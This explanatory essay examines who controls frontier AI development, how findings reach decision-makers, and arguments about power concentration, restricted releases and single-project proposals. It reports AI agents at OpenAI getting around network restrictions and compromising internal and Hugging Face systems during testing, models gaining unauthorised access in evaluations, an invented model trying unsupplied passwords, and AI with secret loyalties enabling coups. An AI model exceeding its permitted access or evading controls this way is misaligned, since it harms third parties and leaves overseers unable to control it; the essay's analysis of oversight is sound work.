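# Who controls frontier AI development, and whether they understand the systems they build

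## What it means to control frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing software to analysing contracts. The companies, or divisions of larger companies, that train such models are called labs, and leading examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) writes that a small number of private companies make many of the consequential decisions: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. States, in Chesterman's account, still hold formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic supplies and the companies themselves.

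Several groups have some claim to control over frontier AI. The decision-makers are the executives, directors, trustees and officials who can start, release, restrict or stop a system. How much they control depends on their legal powers and on what they know.

### How a frontier model comes about

Training first requires capital, which investors or a parent company provide. The lab's chief executive and board decide how much to raise and where to commit it. Most of this capital is private. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in the United States in 2024. Much of a lab's capital goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. Executives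 contract for compute well before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do.

Developers then collect, filter and standardise training data. The main training run, called pre-training, uses large amounts of compute and data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has the weights and enough compute can run the model. Further training follows, including reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. These stages overlap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages. Research leads usually choose the data and methods, while executives allocate the compute. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement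 learning, which would make continuing to train a safety decision long before anyone discusses a launch.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers try to measure a model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone prompts it well and gives it suitable tools, which may exceed anything it has yet shown. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Because elicitation techniques keep improving, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) both treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI is now rewriting, staff compile the results into a report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold or needs deeper study.

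The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the lab before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. An episode from that summer shows why. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Outsiders can see less of this stage than of a launch. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to internal use only in some cases. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the company 30 days to publish a discussion after it determines that a model already in internal use falls within the policy's scope.

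Release is the last step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the deployment decision as determining whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. A lab that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can still restrict or withdraw the model later. If the lab instead publishes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, nobody can recall the copies.

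At the companies with the clearest written rules, senior executives make this decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that Amazon's senior leadership makes the "go/no-go" decision after reviewing the tests of its safeguards. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final judgement. Anthropic has amended that policy four times since February (Anthropic, 2026), but *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the same two people were still in charge of the decision in October.

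### Building, checking and stopping

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them. A person can hold one of these powers without the others. Labs build the systems and their own staff check them, though outsiders have recently begun checking them too. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that test or study AI models, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that evaluators of this kind can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

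Labs can pause training or release, and some have done so. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) on 30 November. In both cases the company building the system chose to pause, so neither case shows what happens when someone else wants to stop and management does not.

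Anthropic's written policy leaves the same gap. Since April 2026 it has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026, version history). The duties to delay in version 3.0 are narrower. One applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The company must then wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

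### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to make decisions, which may come from votes, board seats or a statute. It can differ from ownership, because a supervoting share carries more votes than its portion of the company's value would give. Those who hold formal control may also have to consider more than shareholders' interests. For example, directors of a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, must also weigh a stated public purpose.

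Effective control is the ability to detect a problem and change the outcome in time. Under the fullest definition, from Rosenbacke and colleagues, identifiable people and institutions must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Someone must also answer for failing to use that ability. The right to warn, audit or recommend does not meet this standard.

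They also distinguish technical control, which is people's ability to monitor, constrain or shut down a system, from institutional control, which requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to shut it down. The ability to shut down a system protects nobody if the people who have it don't know there is a reason to use it.

An incident at OpenAI shows that a company can have legal control over its AI systems without understanding them well enough to know when to use it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during the company's internal training and testing. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in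 July. OpenAI's managers had the legal right to shut the agents down throughout, but for about two months they did not understand enough to see a reason to. Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly decline to infer a general rate from one case, but it does establish that a lab with full access to its own systems can notice unusual activity without recognising what it means.

A chip supplier, or a small group of engineers whom the lab cannot replace, may also be able to delay a training run without holding any votes.

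### The chain from engineers to the public

A homeowner who hires a builder faces a principal–agent problem, because the builder (the agent) knows more about the work than the owner (the principal) and their interests only partly overlap. Frontier AI involves a chain of these relationships. The public relies on government, government relies on the labs, a lab's board relies on its executives, and the executives rely on their engineers. Each party has authority over the next but depends on it for information.

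Even the engineers who build a model cannot determine its abilities just by inspecting its weights. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but the explanations are only partial, so engineers rely on tests. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

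Information is lost between engineers and executives mainly because findings are summarised on the way up, and some of this loss is unavoidable. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. No chief executive reads that many transcripts, so somebody lower down decides which tests to run, which incidents count as minor and what goes into the summary. These choices can settle a release decision before it reaches the top. Reporting thresholds also limit what executives learn. Amazon's evaluation team must report to senior leadership any result above the company's threshold for a critical capability, but need not report one just below it. Anthropic has some protection against such losses. Separate reviewers criticise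 the experts' draft report, and their comments go to the chief executive with it. Staff with regular clearance can read the final report unredacted and file anonymous complaints.

A board is more likely to receive information late than to be denied it. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic sends the risk report and the internal criticism to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors, promptly after executives approve the report. Directors can still object, but by then objecting means trying to reverse a decision already made. Both bodies must explicitly approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose similar risks anyway. A change in April also entitled the trust to regular briefings and let it request an outside review.

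Governments are less directly involved in development. Segal argues that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so governments may be unprepared for a sudden advance and may miss weaknesses. Laws in California and the European Union now require labs to report some risks and incidents, but the labs make the first judgement. OpenAI, for example, investigates an incident itself, assesses whether the law requires a report, and then notifies the authorities.

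The public gets the least detailed version of Anthropic's risk reports. The company redacts them for reasons that include trade secrets, privacy, legal duties and the danger that a reader might misuse the details. The danger of misuse is a serious reason, since a full account of a model's weaknesses would also help an attacker. As a partial remedy, Anthropic commits to having an external party review a nearly complete text when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model.

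### A release decision

Sharma imagines a company preparing for a launch after it has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma asks who can insist on a delay, and whether that decision would stand if the chief executive objected. In the following invented case, the chief executive never learns that there is anything to object to.

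A lab plans to release a model on Thursday. Its rule is to hold back any model that, in more than 1 per cent of test runs, tries to use passwords nobody gave it. The testers count 3 attempts in 400 runs, or 0.75 per cent, and the model passes. On Tuesday night an engineer repeats the test with a longer time limit, closer to the way customers will use the product, and counts 4 attempts in 20 runs. Twenty runs are few, so she asks for another week to test further. Neither she nor her manager has the power to hold the release. Her manager adds a sentence to an appendix saying that behaviour under extended settings needs further study. On Wednesday the chief executive reads a two-page summary, sees that the model passed and approves the launch.

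Nobody lied, and everyone followed the procedure, but the engineer's finding never reached the chief executive, who had the authority to delay the release. The engineer had no such authority. To fix this, the lab could let a finding like this one hold a release until someone senior answers it in writing, though weak evidence might then delay good products. Or it could send every anomaly to the chief executive, who would soon have to sort through many false alarms. Even if she had seen the engineer's result, the chief executive might still have gone ahead, and that might have been the right decision.

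### Three views

Observers draw three conclusions from this arrangement. Some hold that too few people decide, since a handful of founders, executives and investors make choices for everyone without a mandate. Others think a small frontier is safer, because a few known companies are easier to secure and supervise than many. A third group believes that nobody is in control, because competition, speed and poor understanding have left the people with formal power unable to use it. Which view is right depends largely on facts about who holds the votes, how much power the suppliers of money, chips and engineering have, whether leaders know what their systems can do, whether warnings reach them, whether governments can overrule them, and whether the public notices. The facts about leaders' knowledge and the warnings they receive matter most in deciding between the views. If leaders understand their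 systems and hear of trouble in time, the argument is mainly about who should lead and how many leaders there should be. If they do not, replacing them or adding more will not by itself give anyone control.

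## The case that too few people decide

Those who hold this view argue that decisions about frontier AI affect everyone, yet the public did not choose the people who make them. They also argue that rulers and owners have always needed other people's cooperation, which has limited what they could do. AI that replaces labour would remove that need, they say, so the control that a few people hold now, or gain soon, could become permanent.

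Rose Hadshar, who works at the research group Forethought, gives the fullest statement of the argument in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She is mostly concerned with AI systems far more capable than today's, but the complaint about accountability does not depend on predicting such systems.

### Decisions without a mandate

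A lab's choices affect people who never use its products. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, lists cyberattacks, effects on mental health and risks to children among the harms already occurring, and notes that the companies themselves warn of a chance of human extinction. Austin quotes a Politico interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained how his company's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. In Altman's view, society ought to "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for the sake of people's agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to decide how much risk to run.

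Austin makes the same complaint about officials. At the end of September 2026, President Trump brought the heads of the frontier companies to Washington, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that appears to let them meet regularly to set safety standards. The next morning the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, disclosed an investigation into several of the signatories, although he had attended the signing. As Austin reads these events, the administration can now endorse the cooperation it likes and threaten the rest with antitrust law, and no legislature or public vote has approved the arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are meanwhile setting up a joint body to coordinate testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the self-regulator of US stockbrokers, but unlike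 that organization, theirs would not be overseen by a government agency.

The obvious objection is that voters elected the president who struck this bargain, which gives him more of a mandate than any company's chief executive has. Austin replies that the administration is overriding what most Americans tell pollsters they want. Unelected managers at drug companies and carmakers also make life-and-death decisions, but they must follow product rules that public bodies wrote, while the labs still write most of the tests that their own models must pass. To that extent, the accountability argument seems sound, and it would hold even if AI never became much more capable than it is today.

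Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reported in August that Altman himself feared control of AI could end up in too few hands. His later remark about agency suggests one remedy, which is to give many people the technology and tolerate some of the harm they do with it. This remedy also suits OpenAI's business, because the company sells access to its models. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is incomplete, because even with wide access the lab still decides whether to build a model and on what terms anyone may use it.

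### Why rulers and owners have needed other people

Like elections, the need for large workforces has helped keep power in check. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, Hadshar notes, and it takes about 1.5 million to run Amazon. Workers can strike, leak information or work slowly, so whoever directs them has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable.

Governments depend on their people in a similar way. Healthy and contented citizens work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less, so even a selfish government has a reason to look after them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to look after its citizens.

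Leaders also depend on the people around them. Stead and Hobbs observe in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that a head of state has needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might join a coup, and that a company's leader has needed directors and senior executives. Loyal AI systems could carry out a leader's will without them. A president who orders an unlawful crackdown today needs thousands of soldiers and police officers, some of whom will refuse. A president with an obedient automated force would need only a way to give it orders. The check that comes from needing people's cooperation could therefore disappear without any change in the law. Something similar could happen inside a lab, where engineers can now delay a training run by refusing to work on it, but could not if AI systems did their jobs.

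States that live on oil revenue offer a partial historical test of this argument, because they rely less on taxing their citizens. Many of them have poor democratic records, as the argument predicts. Norway, though, grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, so strong institutions can survive when a government relies less on taxes. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and ministries. The need for cooperation has also protected people less than the argument can suggest, though losing even a weak protection matters if nothing replaces it. By Hadshar's own count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the Khmer Rouge found enough people willing to help murder a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

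Forecasts of when AI might replace labour are unreliable. Hadshar cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047. When asked about automating all human occupations, the same researchers gave 2116. The two questions sound nearly alike, but the answers are 69 years apart. The argument depends only on AI being able to replace the people whose refusal would matter, so it doesn't require AI that can replace most shop assistants or plumbers.

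### From a lead to lasting control

Hadshar describes several ways in which a workforce of AI systems might put someone in charge of a country. The most direct is a military coup. Developers might train military AI systems to obey a particular official instead of the law, or someone might build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. A company or country with a large advantage in hacking could also take over many military systems at once. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that this closely resembles the more familiar fear that superhuman AI will want power and seize it for itself, except that here a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. They suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads on superhuman AI.

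Wealth could have the same effect more slowly. If AI learns to do AI research, each generation of systems may help to build a better one, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* that even if the labs started almost level, a lead that stayed the same in calendar time would grow in capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading models double in some useful measure of ability every year. A lab three months ahead would then have models about 19 per cent more capable than its rival's. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead would make them eight times as capable. A company so far ahead could sell to a government that had no alternative supplier, or keep its best systems to itself and develop weapons.

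Hadshar's profile includes a fictional scenario in which a company called Apex AI gains power without a coup. Apex automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and lab executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex and a partner 60 per cent of AI compute, the council's economic models predict collapse and the attempt fails. By 2035 Apex's systems draft most of the proposals the council considers and evaluate the options. The executives could seize the council outright but have no need to. The scenario is stylised, as Hadshar says, but it relies on a familiar mechanism, the influence of whoever prepares the papers for a meeting.

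Elections might even continue. In an interview that Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Hadshar described a United States where the candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins, and voters go along because they are getting rich. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. People might not notice the change, particularly if the AI systems they consult favour the companies that built them.

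Past concentrations of power have usually ended. Dictators die, workers strike, soldiers change sides and rival states grow stronger. Hadshar argues that AI could weaken all these checks. Workers whose labour is no longer needed cannot usefully strike, an uprising has little chance against an automated army, and AI systems could preserve a dead ruler's values indefinitely. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. Stead and Hobbs call concentration of power extreme only when a small group has severely disempowered most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result.

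Hadshar considers two reasons life under such rulers might still be good and finds neither very persuasive. AI could make nearly everyone rich, and rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents. But a ruler whom nobody can remove also has no reason to keep promises to the people. Even kindly rulers, in her view, would impose a narrow set of values on the future and might never examine those values.

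### The Forethought estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The post, by a pseudonymous author, appeared on 26 November 2026 and links to Forethought's newsletter.

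Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. The author gives these routes a lower figure because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

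The headline figure is conditional on both assumptions. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both hold should count about 11.5 percentage points of risk from this source, plus whatever risk remains if either fails. The threshold also matters, because a ruling group of 30 would not be counted. The 8 per cent does not cover everything the labs might contribute, because a lab is also a partner in one of the two largest routes.

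The numbers rest almost entirely on judgement. The author says that the ranges are wide and that the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep a forecaster consistent and help others see where they disagree, but it adds no evidence about the world, and no one has a record of past cases to check the inputs against. Small differences in the inputs compound. If a route needed three steps, each with a 60 per cent chance, it would succeed about 22 per cent of the time, but at 50 per cent a step it would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time.

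The estimate is also not independent support for Hadshar's profile, because she works at Forethought and counts only a few dozen people working on the problem. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because it comes with a reason that others can examine. That reason assumes a government would notice in time that a company's power was growing. It might not if the company kept its best systems to itself, as in the case Cotra describes.

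### Does control of development bring power over outcomes?

A lab decides what to build and who may use it, but power is broader than that. Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define it as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. Suppose a ministry uses a lab's model to process benefit claims, and the lab demands better terms for itself. The ministry can switch if two other labs sell equally good models, but if none does and the ministry has dismissed its caseworkers, it will probably have to accept.

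At present the ministry could switch to another lab's model. Cotra wrote in June that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) go further and argue that new frontier models become commodities within months. They point out that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. They expect the most lasting wealth from AI to go to whoever holds the scarce positions that machine intelligence must pass through before it is useful. If they are right, the labs' owners may turn out less powerful than they look, but a few holders of scarce positions would still capture the gains, so the concern about concentration would remain.

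Competition may not last, either. Cotra fears that automated research could end it, and a financial crash could too. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Competition also protects customers better than it protects bystanders. A customer who dislikes one lab's terms can go to another, but someone who wants all the labs to slow down can't get that by switching labs. Competition therefore does much to answer the fear of a private monopoly but very little to answer Austin.

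As AI gets cheaper, ordinary people gain power too. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, sketches a hopeful scenario in which citizens use cheap AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, accept that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but argue that it also helps activists organize and makes corruption harder to hide. These gains are real, but whether they shift the balance of power depends on what AI the powerful have at the same time, and labs already use some models they have not released. Cotra would therefore require labs to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to put the law above the company, with outsiders verifying both. Cotra also considers keeping several companies closely matched, but concedes that a tighter race leaves less room for safety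 work.

The objection that governments can intervene is the strongest of these, since states have far more coercive power than any lab. Most powerful people would also lose if a small group took over, so they have good reason to resist, provided they can tell what is happening. But intervention can shift power to the government without dispersing it. One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the executive branch controlling the release of models and the aims their developers give them. Hadshar similarly argues that oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official. The Forethought ranking, in which heads of government are involved in most of the risk, suggests the same. Where releasing the most capable systems widely would be unsafe, Hadshar proposes giving access to several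 trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, so that neither the company nor the president has exclusive access.

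## The case for keeping the frontier in few hands

People who favour keeping the frontier in few hands have several reasons for thinking it safer, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Someone can hold this view without trusting founders or presidents.

### Fewer companies to watch

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in chipmaking have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government could require a risk assessment before each training run and deny chips to any company that refused.

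A small group can also reach agreements more easily. Four labs form six pairs in which each lab has to trust the other to keep its promises, while forty labs form 780. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

Belfield accepts that the approach would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, ended the need for giant data centres. A group small enough to agree on safety could also agree on prices, or on what to tell an inspector.

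### The least cautious developer

In 1859 a wealthy grazier imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same and had not, but it took only one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them. This can go wrong even if nobody is selfish or reckless, because honest people sometimes overestimate the value of a step and sometimes underestimate it, and only the overestimates lead to action.

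Suppose n developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if released, and each independently misjudges it with probability p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one releases its model with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each developer errs | At least one release, 4 developers | At least one release, 40 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 3.9 per cent | 33.1 per cent |
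| 5 per cent | 18.5 per cent | 87.1 per cent |

Forty developers would each have to err only about 0.5 per cent of the time, roughly a tenth as often as each of the four, to bring their combined risk down to 18.5 per cent. The calculation matters most for open-weight models, even those far behind the frontier, because nobody can recall them after release.

The formula holds only if developers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful. Labs that use similar tests probably miss some of the same problems. If they all misjudged the same models, forty labs would be no more dangerous than four. Competition, however, makes additional labs more dangerous, because a developer who expects a rival to release anyway has less reason to wait.

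Developers could also reduce the risk by voting on releases, without cutting their number. If four developers with a 5 per cent error rate agreed to release only when at least three of them approved, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.05 per cent. Forty developers bound by a majority vote would be far safer than four acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues favour such arrangements, and cite the American microbiologists who in 1974 stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year had agreed guidelines. But it is difficult to get forty competitors to accept a vote and obey it, and a smaller group would make this easier.

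A rule against acting alone can also stop people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that it might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, sides with the dissidents. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to remember the mavericks who succeeded than the ones who did damage. For AI, whether the rule is worth having depends on how bad the worst release could be, and those who fear a catastrophe will reasonably give up some good releases to avoid it.

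### Founders who can afford to wait, and engineers who know

Companies release models quickly partly because shareholders want a return, and partly because of competition and limited cash, as Belfield notes. A founder with supervoting shares can resist the other shareholders. Suppose a three-month delay for safety testing would cut a lab's value by $1 billion. A founder with 10 per cent of the shares and most of the votes would lose $100 million, but the investors who lost the other $900 million could not remove her.

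They also cannot remove her if she ignores her safety team and releases the model early. Insulation makes a founder's judgement matter more, and it leads to caution only if the founder is cautious. It also does not protect her from rivals or from running out of money.

Another argument for leaving decisions with the labs is that the people who build a model know the most about it. They see its abilities first and can test it most thoroughly. This is a good reason to involve engineers in the decisions, but a weaker one for letting their employer decide alone. A drug company also knows its drug better than the regulator does, but the law still requires it to hand over the trial data.

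### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied these arguments to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It wanted the organisations that maintain important software to fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools, and it had to develop safeguards that could block dangerous uses before any wider release.

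Anthropic chose eleven launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. By June the first participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It selected organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and required them to meet its security standards. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the restriction could provide only a little extra time. In October it moved the partners into a wider programme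 with three tiers of access that security professionals could apply to join.

In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of compute (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

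European officials had less influence. In May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access to the model, and that European banks had none while their largest American competitors did. OpenAI, which was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the EU, said that labs should not be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety". Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted there, defended Anthropic by suggesting that it might be limiting leaks by choosing testers with a proven record, which Britain's AI Security Institute had and the EU's AI Office did not. On 1 July the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Anthropic had offered the agency access by then, but a US export ban had intervened.

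Security specialists disagreed about whether the restriction was justified. The software developer Simon Willison supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, but he did not doubt that the danger was real. He pointed out that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. But finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack. Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model produced two. That difference is a better reason for the restriction than the number of flaws the model found.

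A few days later Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, credited Anthropic with trying to act responsibly but objected that the public could not judge its decision. Anthropic had disclosed that human reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but not how often the model raised false alarms about sound code, so outsiders could not tell whether the published successes were typical. Schneier and Lie also doubted that fifty organisations could replace the wider research community, especially for medical devices and industrial controls, which Anthropic's own engineers lack the knowledge to audit. The June expansion partly met this second objection, but Anthropic chose the new members too, and patients whose hospital was not on the list had no say.

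### Proposals for a single project

Some people who fear China, and others who fear billionaires, want to limit frontier AI development to one project under public control. Most are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. In 2024 a US government commission on relations with China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts. Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that the leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, with the US government in charge. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called for public ownership, arguing that oligarchs cannot be trusted with such a weapon.

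Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. With no Western rival to beat, the project could take more time over testing, and allies who disliked its direction could withdraw. Belfield ranks it against private development and a purely American project on seven criteria, placing it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements. Belfield concedes that the US government would probably make the decisions and only consult its partners, and that heavy secrecy could stop people from checking the facts, as it did when American officials wrongly feared a Soviet lead in bombers and missiles.

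Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation set up to run communications satellites. Nine founding countries would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, whose leaders would all have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

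The switches would protect against an American takeover, but they could also let a single founder force a shutdown. If any founder could use them alone, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 37 per cent. If several had to agree, the United States would be harder to stop. The proposal's author tentatively prefers it to the alternatives, but lists concentration of power and bureaucracy among the main doubts and has since become more hesitant. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government.

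Forethought's earlier note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is "probably net bad". A single project would have fewer security systems for a thief to break into, but it would be a more tempting target, and China might speed up its own work in response. The project could let private companies adapt and sell its models, which would spread the benefits, but without competitors it could later withdraw that permission. All these designs share this weakness, since their safeguards would depend on a very powerful organisation keeping to rules it had agreed to follow.

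### The case for letting outsiders in

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026 by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, is the most direct reply to this whole approach. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but argues that keeping it inside a few companies makes mistakes harder to find. "Safety is error correction," he writes. Medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover faults. Yet the universities behind many of AI's founding discoveries can barely get access to the systems that grew out of them.

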